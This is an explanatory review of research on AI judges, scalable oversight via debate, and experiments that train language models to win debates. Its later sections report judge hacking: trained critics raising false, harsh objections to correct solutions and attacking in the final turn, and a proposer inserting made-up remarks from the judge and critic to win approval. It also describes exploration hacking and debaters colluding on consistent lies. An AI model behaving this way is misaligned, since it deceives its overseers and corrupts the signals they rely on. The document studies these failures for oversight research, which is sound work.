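When a developer replaces a judge with a newer model, scores may change even though the evaluated outputs are the same. The new judge may be more accurate, have different biases, or suit that dataset better. Yang, Hou and Yang studied this in their July 2026 audit using two series of judges: four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and four successive releases of MiniMax.

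On three datasets of paired answers, only two of 18 comparisons between models adjacent in size or release order showed a reliable improvement, both between the two smallest Qwen models. No MiniMax release differed from the previous one by more than 2.2 percentage points. The effect of size also depended on the data. Going from the smallest to the largest Qwen raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3% to 67.8%, but on PandaLM, a broader set of paired answers, accuracy was 77.9% for the smallest and 76.9% for the largest. Different models came first on different datasets. A developer who switches judges should therefore grade the old outputs again with the new judge before concluding that a product has improved.

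More accurate judges had less bias on LLMBar. The smallest Qwen changed 32.0% of its verdicts when the order of the answers changed, compared with 11.7% to 14.7% for the MiniMax models. A measure of bias towards meaningless padding fell from 0.547 to about 0.13. Across the eight judges, the correlation between accuracy and the rate of changed verdicts was −0.957. This does not necessarily contradict the finding on self-preference, because a judge can become better at comparing two answers regardless of order and still prefer its own style. The audit did not measure self-preference.

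When pairs of judges in the audit discussed their verdicts, the largest gains came from pairing a weak judge with a strong one. Qwen3-4B reached 89.7% on LLMBar with GLM-5.1 as its partner, up from 61.7% alone. But GLM-5.1 scored 90.0% by itself, so using it alone would have worked at least as well. Pairs from the same family and pairs of strong judges gained only 0.5 to 5.0 points between the first round and the last.

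Even these gains are hard to interpret, because the program counted unreadable first replies as votes for answer A. It didn't save the raw replies, so checking how often this happened would require rerunning the experiment. A weak judge that only started using the required format in the second round would look as if its partner had persuaded it.

### Why more votes may add little

A designer can collect separate verdicts and take a vote instead of having judges discuss. Suppose each of five judges is right 70% of the time. The majority is right 83.7% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 70% of the time if they always make the same errors, in which case the four extra judges add cost without improving accuracy.

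Yang, Hou and Yang sampled the same model several times and measured the correlation between its errors (*r*). They modelled the votes with a beta-binomial distribution, which gives each question its own probability that a vote will be right. The more these probabilities differ between questions, the higher the correlation. When individual votes are 70% accurate, this distribution gives a five-vote majority an accuracy of 70.7% at *r* = 0.68 and 70.0% at *r* = 0.95.

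The measured correlations on LLMBar were 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen. Going from one vote to five raised the smallest Qwen model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Combining different models also helped less than it would have if their votes were independent. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026), which had leading models evaluate debate systems, found strong agreement among the judges, partly because some came from the same model family. Accuracy estimates based on their consensus did not reliably match the official scores.

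### D3: advocates and a jury

The most favourable evidence for debate as a scoring tool comes from Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi (2024), in *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)*. Their system chooses between two written answers as follows:

1. Each answer gets one or more *advocates*, models with a prompt to defend it as persuasively as possible.
2. The system removes anything that identifies the source of an argument, so that the judge and jurors can't favour a particular model.
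3. A judge scores both defences from 1 to 20 on six criteria, including accuracy, depth and success in answering the opponent, and writes feedback.
4. Five jurors read the whole transcript and vote separately. Each has a persona: a retired ethics professor, an environmental activist, a business owner, a social worker and a technology entrepreneur.
5. The majority wins, and the judge's scores break any tie.

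In the one-round version, three advocates per answer write in parallel and the system merges their arguments. In the other version, a single advocate per answer argues over several rounds, using the judge's feedback and the opponent's last argument. This debate stops when the gap between the two scores stabilizes or when it reaches its limit of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Of 1,200 such debates, 58% had converged by the second round. Continuing them anyway changed the verdict in only 6% of cases.

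With GPT-4-Turbo in every role, a single judge matched the human preference on MT-Bench 72.5% of the time, compared with 85.1% for the one-round version and 86.3% for the multi-round version. The gains on two other datasets were between 13 and 16 points. The one-round version used about 3.6 times as many tokens as the single judge, and the multi-round version used about 5.5 times as many.

To find out which parts of the system were responsible, Harrasse and colleagues varied the jury:

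| Jury | Agreement with humans | Same verdict in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| One juror, no persona | 72.5% | 81.7% |
| One juror with a persona | 74.8% | 83.2% |
| Five jurors, no personas | 81.3% | 90.1% |
| Five jurors with personas | 85.1% | 94.8% |

They attribute most of the improvement to the larger jury and the rest to personas. The choice of personas hardly mattered. Random sets of five from a pool of 50 averaged 85.9% in a separate test, compared with 86.1% for the chosen five and 82.7% for jurors without personas.

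The table doesn't show that the debate helped. One juror without a persona scored the same as the ordinary single judge. If that juror read the debate, it made no difference to the score. If not, going from one juror to five also added the debate, so we can't tell whether the debate or the extra jurors raised the score. None of the set-ups had five jurors voting without a debate.

The table also shows a gain of 10.3 points from one persona juror to five, which is more than majority voting can explain if the reported agreement rate applies to the same questions. Pairs of persona jurors agreed on 89.5% of verdicts on average, so they disagreed on 10.5%. A majority gains most over its average member when the jury splits 3–2 in favour of the right answer. The majority is then right while only 60% of the jurors are, a gain of 40 points, and six of the ten possible pairs of jurors disagree. The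 gain can therefore be at most two-thirds of the disagreement rate, or 7 points here. Unless the agreement figure comes from an easier set of questions, something besides voting must have changed.

Other results are weaker than the headline figures. When Harrasse and colleagues ran the one-round version with Llama 3 70B on 100 questions, it scored 73.9%, compared with 68.3% for a single judge and 73.1% for ChatEval, an earlier multi-agent system. They report that personas added 5.7 points on subjective tasks and 0.5 on objective ones, but the resulting accuracies (80.9% and 80.6%) can't average to the overall 85.1%. Their proof that debate converges on the true difference between two answers assumes that the expected score gap converges on it, which is the main thing in doubt. One of the judge's prompts also asks for feedback that will make the scores diverge, so a widening gap may partly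 reflect that instruction.

### Panels that made scoring worse

In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that debate made judges less consistent. In their set-up, a judge scores two answers, a critic responds, and the judge can revise its scores over three rounds. They ran each debate twice, the second time with an irrelevant change, such as reversing the order of the answers, padding one of them, or adding a claim that most people prefer one. They measured consistency as the share of verdicts that stayed the same.

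Consistency fell after the first round in all nine pairings of judge and critic and did not recover. When DeepSeek-V3 debated a copy of itself on MT-Bench, the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the order of the answers was reversed fell from 82.1% to 71.5%, and it was 71.7% after three rounds. The critic's prompt encouraged it to disagree with the judge, so it could lead the judge to abandon a correct verdict. Ma and colleagues call the effect amplified bias, but their measure counts every changed verdict, including random changes, which are more likely in a longer exchange. They also didn't measure whether the new verdicts were closer to human ones.

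The result reversed when the critic used PINE, a method that alters how a model processes its input so that the order of the answers has no effect. GPT-4o-mini's consistency when the answer order was reversed was 79.3% without a debate, 81.7% after one round with this critic and 83.1% after three. Ma and colleagues also tested *meta-judges*, which read several judges' verdicts and either select one or write their own. Overall, their consistency was typically within 2% of a single judge's. With four verdicts to read, they sometimes showed less position bias, with GPT-4o-mini's consistency rising from 79.3% to 85.4% on one dataset.

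Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared panels with human ratings in *Beyond Consensus*. Six small and mid-sized models scored 600 Korean essays and 700 news summaries from 1 to 5 on several criteria. The largest open model had 27 billion parameters. In the main panel, a strict judge and a lenient judge scored the text separately, read each other's scores and reasons, and revised their own scores over four rounds. The final score was the average of the two judges' scores. Song and colleagues also tested two neutral judges, a strict judge alone, and a strict–lenient panel whose members could read each other's reasons but not the scores.

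In the table, error is the root-mean-square difference from the human score, which gives extra weight to large misses. Rank correlation measures how closely the judge's ranking of the texts matches the human ranking, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Set-up (average of six models) | Essays: error | Essays: rank correlation | Summaries: error | Summaries: rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 0.644 | 0.504 | 0.682 | 0.458 |
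| Two neutral judges | 0.733 | 0.451 | 0.687 | 0.447 |
| Strict and lenient judges | 0.935 | 0.424 | 0.813 | 0.409 |
| Strict and lenient, scores hidden | 1.040 | 0.399 | 0.994 | 0.368 |
| Strict judge alone | 0.973 | 0.499 | 0.884 | 0.447 |

The single judge did best on average, and the strict role caused most of the panel's worse performance. Human raters gave the essays an average of 3.49. A lenient judge alone gave 3.57 and a strict judge alone gave 2.73, which average to about 3.15. After discussion, the panel's average was 2.90. The strict judge influenced the lenient one more than vice versa, perhaps because it's easier to point out a flaw than to prove that a text has none. With both Qwen models, the judges agreed almost completely after one exchange, but on a score far below the human one.

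Some models were exceptions to the average. With Qwen3.5-27B, the newer of the two largest models, two neutral judges did better than one on both tasks, and with Gemma 3 27B, the strict–lenient panel did no significant harm on the essays. A lenient judge alone had a lower error than the ordinary single judge on both tasks (0.582 and 0.498), though it ranked the texts less well. Most of these models gave lower scores than the human raters did, so a prompt that raised all their scores would reduce the error without improving their judgement.

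### Why the results conflict

Part of the explanation is that D3 picks the better of two answers, while the panels in *Beyond Consensus* give a text an absolute score. If a strict juror takes one point off both hospital summaries, the winner stays the same but both scores are wrong. This can't be the whole explanation, because the strict–lenient panels also ranked the texts less well than a single judge did.

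The roles also differ. D3 gives each answer an advocate, so the judge faces pressure from both sides. The critic in Ma and colleagues' experiment argues against whatever the judge has just decided, and the strict judge in Song and colleagues' experiment pushes every score down. When Song and colleagues replaced the strict and lenient roles with neutral ones, most of the loss disappeared.

How the final decision is made may matter even more. D3's jurors take no part in the argument and vote without seeing one another's votes, so one juror's mistake can't spread to the rest. In the other two studies, the models that argued also produced the final scores. This difference could explain why, compared with a single judge, D3 changed fewer verdicts when the order of the answers was swapped and Ma and colleagues' debates changed more, even though both studies used questions from MT-Bench.

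Finally, Harrasse and colleagues compared D3 with a weak baseline, a single GPT-4-Turbo judge. They did not prompt that judge to use a rubric, analyze step by step and judge the answers in both orders, a combination that added 11.5 points for Claude and 7.5 for Gemini Flash in Soumik's study. Those gains can't simply be subtracted from D3's, since the judges differ and Soumik's labels include ties. None of these studies ran a fair test, which would give a well-prompted judge the same token budget as D3 and have five jurors vote both with and without the advocates' arguments.

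## Why might rewarding debaters for winning favour the truth?

The theoretical case for debate depends on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If they are right, a debater that lies will usually lose, because the zero-sum reward gives its opponent an incentive to find the refutation.

Irving and colleagues hope that training will then lead to a *Nash equilibrium*, where neither debater can gain by changing only its own strategy. They also hope that at this equilibrium both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They treat the central claim as an empirical one that may hold for some questions and judges but not others. Theorists have tried to find out what it depends on.

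### Narrowing a question until the judge can check it

Suppose the judge can add, and can test whether one small number is prime, but has no time to count primes. Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16. There are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Irving and colleagues describe a debate that would expose her:

1. Alice must say how her seven primes divide between 0–7 and 8–15. She says four and three. Bob knows that the upper half contains only 11 and 13, so he challenges the three.
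2. Alice divides the three into one prime in 8–11 and two in 12–15. Bob challenges the two.
3. Alice claims one prime in 12–13 and one in 14–15. Bob challenges the second of these.
4. Alice has to name the prime, and says 15. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Bob wins.

Alice could have hidden the error elsewhere, but her parts must add up to her total, so a false total forces her to make at least one false claim in every round. Each round halves the range, so sixteen numbers take four rounds and a billion take about 30. If Alice had given the true total, six, Bob would have had no false claim to challenge.

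Irving and colleagues generalise this with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. A judge who checks a single proposed solution can handle problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. If two debaters take turns and play optimally, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that need only a moderate amount of memory, however long they take. Perfect play in a turn-limited game of Go is one example. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge makes no mistakes about the last step.

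"AI Safety via Debate" also describes a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels. The honest debater won 88.9% of the debates when the liar had to commit to a particular wrong digit in advance, and 74.4% when it did not. Commitment makes a liar easier to catch because it can't change its story, which is also why Alice's parts must add up.

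### When the debate is too short

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) models debates in which the debaters can only reveal individual facts. A world is a list of features w = (w₁, w₂, …), each between 0 and 1, drawn from a probability distribution that the judge knows. The question is what value some function f(w), also between 0 and 1, takes in that world. Both debaters see the whole world. They name answers a₁ and a₂ at the same time, then take turns revealing features until each has revealed N. Debaters gain nothing by lying about a feature, because the judge could check it.

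The judge's final estimate, f̂, is the expected value of f given the revealed features. The judge computes it as if nobody had chosen those features strategically. Debater 1 then receives

u₁ = |f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|

and debater 2 receives −u₁, so the debater whose answer is closer to the judge's estimate wins.

Suppose a smaller trial of evening clinics covers three hospitals, and waiting times fell at all three. The debaters must answer whether waiting times fell at every hospital (1 for yes, 0 for no). Before the debate, the judge believes there is a 50% chance that they fell at each hospital, independently of the others. An honest debater answers 1 and reveals the result for one hospital at a time. Its opponent answers 0 and reveals irrelevant facts, such as the colour of the waiting rooms.

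| Facts revealed by each debater | Judge's final estimate | Reward for the honest debater |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | +1 |

When each debater reveals one fact, the false answer, "no", wins, though the most persuasive answer is 1/4, the judge's final estimate. If waiting times had risen at one hospital, revealing that hospital would have settled the question at once. A short debate therefore favours "no" on this question, even when the judge reasons correctly from everything revealed.

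Kovařík and Carey prove that the accurate answer is optimal whenever the question depends on at most N features, because either debater can then reveal all of them without the other's help. With one more relevant feature, the error can be as high as 1. On some questions, the judge also stays undecided until the end. For example, a judge asked whether the number of hospitals with shorter waits is odd would stay at 50% until the last hospital was known. A debater can also stall by revealing an apparent problem that the opponent must use a turn to explain away.

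Debate does better when each argument is independent evidence, because the arguments' effects on the log-odds then add up. Even then, short debates favour a side with a few strong arguments over one with many weak ones. Suppose the judge starts at even odds, and ten facts each add 0.5 to the log-odds of "yes" while two facts each subtract 2. All twelve together give +1, or a 73% chance of "yes". If each side can present only two facts, the total is 1 − 4 = −3, or about a 5% chance.

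The prime-counting debate was so efficient because Alice had to make claims about whole ranges and Bob could pursue the false one. Feature debate leaves out such high-level claims, which Kovařík and Carey acknowledge may be critical to the success of debate. Their results apply to debates in which debaters can only present facts and the judge will hear only a limited number of them.

### Why pay two partisans to investigate?

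The debaters in these models already know the facts. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, give a separate argument for using partisans when someone has to find the facts first. In their model, as restated by Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) in *Sequential Advocacy*, a decision-maker can adopt policy A, adopt the opposing policy B, or keep the status quo. Evidence for only one policy justifies adopting it. Evidence for both cancels out, so the decision-maker keeps the status quo, just as with no evidence. The decision-maker can't verify how hard anyone searched, and can base payments only on the final decision.

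A neutral investigator who finds evidence on both sides therefore earns the same as one who never looked. In an example with invented numbers, searching for evidence on one side costs $1,000 of effort and succeeds 30% of the time.

- *One investigator* receives a bonus if the decision is A or B. Searching one side gives a 30% chance of the bonus. Searching both gives 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42%, so the second search adds only 12 points. The bonus must be at least $1,000 / 0.12, or about $8,333, to make that search worthwhile. The expected payment is then $3,500 for $2,000 of effort.
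- *Two advocates* each search one side and receive a bonus only if their own policy wins. Each has a 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% chance, so a bonus of about $4,762 covers the effort. The expected payments total $2,000.

If the investigator can see the result of one search before starting the other, even the $8,333 bonus doesn't ensure that both searches happen. After finding evidence for A, the investigator would lose the bonus by also finding evidence for B, and so has no reason to look for it.

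The model assumes that nobody can forge or conceal evidence, which is a strong assumption when debaters can choose what to quote. It also assumes that the decision-maker responds correctly to the evidence and, as Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017) point out in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, can commit in advance to payments based on the outcome. The payments are not zero-sum, unlike those in Irving and colleagues' game, because neither advocate earns anything under the status quo.

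Timing can weaken the advantage. If one advocate finds evidence early, the other can at best restore the status quo, and will stop searching unless they are rewarded for that outcome too. Beniers and colleagues show that rewarding it means paying the advocates more than is needed to compensate them for their effort. The decision-maker can avoid this overpayment by having the advocates search in turn and setting the second one's bonus after seeing what the first one found.

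### Flaws that neither side can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob always knew which part of Alice's claim was false. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes what happens when he doesn't. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime, and both debaters can run a quick test that shows it isn't. Alice argues that the number has no factor below some value X and none above it. At least one of these statements is false, but to know which, Bob would have to find a factor, and no known method can do that for such numbers on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time. If he guesses, Alice splits the range he chose again, and he will almost certainly end up disputing a true statement.

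Barnes and Christiano call this an *obfuscated argument*, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong but neither can locate the flaw. They don't think this example would fool a judge for long, because Bob could explain that finding factors is much harder than testing for them. They were more worried by their experiments in which people debated physics questions, because they could construct obfuscated arguments for every question they studied. To construct one, a debater chooses a plausible subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it's wrong, then defends that subclaim in the same way. After enough repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has made enough false assumptions to support the wrong answer.

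The judge can't solve the problem by distrusting long arguments, because honest arguments can be long too. One honest physics argument had about 30 steps, with less than half of it written out. The largest disagreement over any final step was between roughly 100% and 96% confidence. A dishonest critic could say of this argument what Bob says of Alice's, that there must be a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust only arguments that are short enough to search for flaws, or robust enough to hold despite a few.

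### Making the prover find the error

The *prover–estimator* protocol reverses the burden. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, no longer require Bob to locate a flaw. Bob, the estimator, only has to give reasonable probabilities, and Alice, the prover, has to show where they are wrong:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states how likely "yes" is. Alice earns an initial reward that is larger, on average, the more Bob's estimate favours her answer.
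2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims, which together imply a new probability for the original claim. Alice gains the difference between the new and old figures if she called the direction correctly, and loses it if she didn't. Bob's reward is the exact opposite.
4. Alice chooses a subclaim, and the process repeats from step 2.
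5. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's estimates.

Suppose Bob gives a claim a probability of 60% and Alice says that is too low. If his estimates for the parts of the claim imply 90%, she gains 0.3 times the weight for that round. The weights increase each round so that an honest prover who finally exposes an inconsistency in Bob's estimates recovers everything she lost earlier.

Now suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither player knows which. Bob gives each part a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably choose a true part, for which Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she obfuscates again, the error shrinks to about 0.01. Alice gains almost nothing from hiding the flaw, because she can't find it either.

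Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees, the first of which required a correction after an error in an earlier preprint:

- *Completeness*: an honest prover who can answer all her own subclaims, and whose argument is stable, has a guaranteed minimum expected reward against any estimator.
- *Soundness*: for every prover, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward close to a limit proportional to how often she answers correctly. This estimator needs more computing power than the prover, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per step, so each step must have few of them.

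An argument is *ρ-stable* if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ = 4. A chain of ten steps that must all be true has ρ = 10, because the ten risks of error can add up. With three levels of subclaims, the honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/256 when ρ is 4 and 1/10,000 when ρ is 10, so a less stable argument gives a much weaker training signal.

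The protocol will reject some correct arguments because they are unstable. Long mathematical proofs are an example, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check those separately. They accept these rejections because the protocol can't distinguish correct unstable arguments from incorrect ones.

### Judges who are consistently wrong

Random mistakes by the judge tend to cancel out over many debates, but debaters can exploit systematic ones. Irving addresses this problem in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), a post for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). He assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, and that we don't know which ones.

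In Irving's proposal, Alice defends a statement and Bob attacks it. Before the debate, Bob chooses a rule that marks at most a fraction ε of all possible questions to the judge. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, Bob can replace the judge's answer with his own. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would still win under any such set of errors. An argument that depends on one mistake by the judge will fail, because Bob can mark that question and change the answer.

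The fraction ε has to refer to some distribution of questions. A judge might be wrong on 1% of the questions people normally ask, but trained debaters might learn to ask only those questions. Irving therefore distinguishes the natural distribution from the one the debaters produce, since the assumption may hold for only one of them.

A commenter raised the separate problem that all the judge's answers bearing on a particular topic may be a tiny fraction of all possible answers, so Bob could overwrite every one of them and even a sound argument would lose. Another commenter asked how anyone could measure ε without a ground truth. Irving replied that larger teams of experts with more time could provide some evidence, or that developers could raise ε until the system stopped being useful and then lower it slightly.

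The proposal also offers little protection against common errors, such as the preference for Markdown that Soumik found in several model judges. If ε were large enough to allow for a bias that frequent, Bob could overturn almost any argument.

### Learning from verdicts

The theorems discussed so far describe good play without showing how debaters would learn it. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study this learning in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. In each round, a Proposer answers a new question, the Proposer and a Responder exchange arguments, and a judge gives a verdict. The debaters know a set of possible judges but not which one they face, and they never see the true answers. A mistake is a round in which the Proposer's answer is false.

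Lechner and colleagues first show that the Responder's objective matters. A perfect Proposer would beat every Responder in every round, so all Responders are equally good when rated by their worst-case losses, even one that always agrees with the Proposer. In one example, the judge adopts the Responder's answer unless the Proposer uses a decisive argument. If the Responder always agrees, the Proposer has a one-in-four chance of starting with a wrong answer and a weak argument, winning every time and never changing. The expected number of mistakes over T rounds is therefore at least T/4. It falls to at most 1.5 if the Responder minimises *regret*, which counts only the losses it could have avoided.

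In another example, even debaters who minimise their worst-case regret make T/2 mistakes in the worst case, whereas cooperating debaters, who jointly try to learn the correct answers, make at most one. On some questions in the example, the Proposer loses half the rounds however well it plays, so a Proposer that guesses at random on an easy question still meets the worst-case standard. If it changed its answer to that question after losing once, it would also make at most one mistake against the same opponent. The example therefore shows that minimising worst-case regret doesn't guarantee learning, but it doesn't show that opposition prevents learning.

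Cooperation also presupposes a solution to a problem that debate was meant to solve. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both agents for honesty, but without an independent definition of honesty, the agents could collude on a consistent set of lies.

The result on faulty judges is more worrying because it applies even when debaters cooperate. Suppose the debaters would make at most d mistakes with a reliable judge, but the judge's verdict is wrong in k rounds. For some sets of possible judges, every learner can be forced to make mistakes in proportion to k × d. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the labels, the number is about k plus a smaller term. With d = 5 and 100 wrong verdicts, the ordinary learner makes somewhat more than 100 mistakes, while the debaters can be forced to make on the order of 500. Lechner and colleagues also give a learning strategy that limits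 the mistakes to 16kd on average.

### What the theorems assume

| Result | Judge | Debaters | Behaviour assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate settles PSPACE problems | Always right about the last step | Unlimited computing power | Optimal play |
| Feature debate | Knows the right probabilities but has limited patience | See every fact and reveal facts truthfully | Nash equilibrium |
| Advocates | Decides correctly and commits to payments | Cannot forge or hide evidence | Each responds optimally to the payments |
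| Prover–estimator | Right in the last round | Honest prover can answer her own subclaims; estimator has more computing power | Estimator responds optimally to the prover |
| Bob's overwriting rule | Wrong on at most a fraction ε | Unlimited computing power | Equilibrium |
| Learnability | One of a known set, wrong in at most k rounds | Know the set but not the judge | Specified learning strategies |

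The prover–estimator result uses a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other chooses the best response to it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a suitable estimator exists by constructing one, but the steps require the true answers. Nobody could carry them out in practice, so training would have to find the estimator some other way.

Training may also fail to settle at an equilibrium. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both agents learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to an agent that starts lying again. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, add the risk of *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying certain high-reward strategies so that training won't reinforce them. For example, both debaters might avoid a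 kind of counterargument that they don't want humans to learn about. Buhl and colleagues' argument for safety requires evidence that this isn't happening, which they say nobody yet knows how to obtain. Even with that evidence, the argument would establish only a limit on how often the trained model is wrong, so they restrict it to settings where a few mistakes can do little damage.

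## What happens when models are trained to win debates?

The theorems about debate describe players who already play well. To find out whether training produces such players, researchers have rewarded language models for winning over a judge. Most of these experiments use the proposer–critic form, in which training can change three things:

- *Answer accuracy*: how often the proposer's answer is correct.
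- *Critique honesty*: whether the critic objects only to real errors and admits it when there are none.
- *Verdict accuracy*: how often the judge accepts correct answers and rejects wrong ones.

The proposer's answers can improve without the judge's verdicts becoming more accurate. Suppose a harsh critic leads the judge to accept only 10% of correct answers and 2% of wrong ones. If 80% of the answers are correct, the judge is right in 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 98% = 27.6% of cases, which is much worse than tossing a coin. But a correct answer is still five times as likely as a wrong one to earn the reward, so training still pushes the proposer towards correct answers. That may be good enough if users will see only the proposer's answer, but not if anyone relies on the judge's verdicts.

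*Judge hacking* means winning by exploiting a judge's systematic errors instead of by being right. Proposers and critics can both learn to do it.

### Debaters with assigned sides

The experiment in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* was the first to show that debate training can make a judge more accurate. Two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model read a short story and defended opposite answers to a question about it. The judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo with extra training on earlier debates, saw only the passages that the debaters quoted. Each debater's reward was

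R = E[p]

where p is the probability that the judge gave to the debater's answer at the end, averaged over possible continuations of the debate. Training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Training a consultant to persuade the judge without an opponent had no clear effect on accuracy.

Refutation seems to have contributed little. The judge was right 77% of the time with debate, and 75% of the time when it read speeches by two consultants who had never seen each other's arguments. It was as accurate after one round of debate, in which nobody could reply, as after two. But after this training, debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than before, while consultants quoted fewer. Because the experimenters assigned the sides, the result concerns only the accuracy of verdicts and can't show whether debate training improves the answers that a model chooses for itself.

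### Better answers, worse verdicts

Later experiments let the proposer choose its answer. In one of them, which Kenton and colleagues compare with their own, researchers trained the model Qwen3-30B-A3B as both proposer and critic on competition problems from a dataset called MATH. The judge was a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B. In the two-turn version, the critic responded to the proposal and the judge decided. In the four-turn version, the proposer could reply to the critique, but the critic then had the last word. The rewards were zero-sum:

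R(proposer) = s and R(critic) = −s

where s is the score that the judge's verdict gives the proposal. For comparison, the researchers also trained a proposer without a critic, using either the judge's verdicts or the true answers as the reward.

Answer accuracy on new problems rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both versions of debate did better than training on the judge's verdicts alone and worse than training on the true answers. With the Qwen model itself as the judge, the methods gave similar results, probably because this judge could recognise correct solutions almost perfectly from the start.

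Verdict accuracy, however, fell sharply after the first 50 training steps in the four-turn version with the Llama judge, mostly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every proposal in harsh, emotive language, for instance by complaining that a correct solution was not a complete proof. In the four-turn version, it also learned to agree with the proposal at first and then attack it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. The same trend appeared more slowly with the stronger judge.

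The critic behaves this way because it is rewarded whenever the judge rejects a proposal, whether or not its objection is true. Answers could still improve because the training algorithm compared eight attempts at each problem and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. Even a judge that rejects nearly everything provides a useful signal if it rejects wrong solutions more often than correct ones.

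The ranking of the methods is weak evidence, since it comes from a single random seed and the researchers put more work into the debate prompts than into those for the lone proposer. The evidence for false critiques is stronger, because they appeared with both judges. The researchers suggest penalising a critic when the proposer can show that an objection is spurious, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time.

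### Debate with a more capable judge

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on harder problems, similar to those in an American high-school mathematics competition. Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, solved 66.7% of the test problems by itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon surpassed it.

Alice, the proposer, received r, her share of the judge's eight votes, and Bob, the critic, received the rest, minus a penalty for writing too much:

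R(Bob) = 1 − r − λ × max(0, w − L)

Here w is the number of words in the critique, L is the word limit and λ is the penalty per extra word. The table shows the highest accuracy that each kind of training reached on problems outside the training set.

| Training | Alice's reward | Bob's reward | Peak answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice alone, with the judge | r | no Bob | 72.6% |
| Debate | r | 1 − r, minus the length penalty | 74.7% |
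| Alice alone, with true answers | 1 if correct, 0 if wrong | no Bob | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the true answers. The gain is only about two percentage points, based on four debate runs and three runs without a critic. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because their calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

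The larger difference came after the peak. When Alice trained alone with the judge, her reward kept rising while her answer accuracy fell. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, measured by the MCC, fell too. With debate, accuracy held near its peak and the MCC stayed stable for much longer. A developer without the true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that stays near its peak is more useful than you would expect from the two-point difference alone.

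Transcripts show that when Alice had no opponent, she fooled the judge by adding comments to her solutions written as if by the judge or by Bob, who wasn't taking part. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile during the day, in order, and the secretary always types the top one. The secretary types letter 8 before lunch. In how many orders could the remaining letters be typed after lunch? Alice answered 128 because she assumed that letter 9 is always typed first after lunch. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it might arrive later in the afternoon. Alice's solution included made-up remarks in which Bob finds no flaws and the judge finds the logic clean. The real judge repeated her argument and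 accepted it. During training, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

With Bob present, Alice didn't develop these habits, although she still took shortcuts. In one debate Bob correctly objected that Alice's minimum depended on a value that the variables couldn't reach. In another he alleged a contradiction in a correct solution, but the judge worked through the algebra and rejected the objection. He also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, which sometimes won him a few of the eight votes but rarely a majority. Not all of Bob's claims were honest, and verdict accuracy held up in these debates partly because the judge checked them.

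All of this concerns mathematics problems with a known final answer. In their summary of the work, Kenton and colleagues give maintainable code as an example of something developers want but can't verify automatically. They expect that on such tasks a judge will find it harder to tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

In preliminary runs without a limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer, and he soon won almost every debate. The judge tended to favour longer text, so Bob could gain votes by adding words whether or not he had found an error. This can be worse for Alice than a harsh opponent, because if Bob wins every vote against correct and wrong solutions alike, r is zero for both and Alice's reward doesn't distinguish between them. Kenton and colleagues think debate training leads to judge hacking by default unless the designer restricts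 the players.

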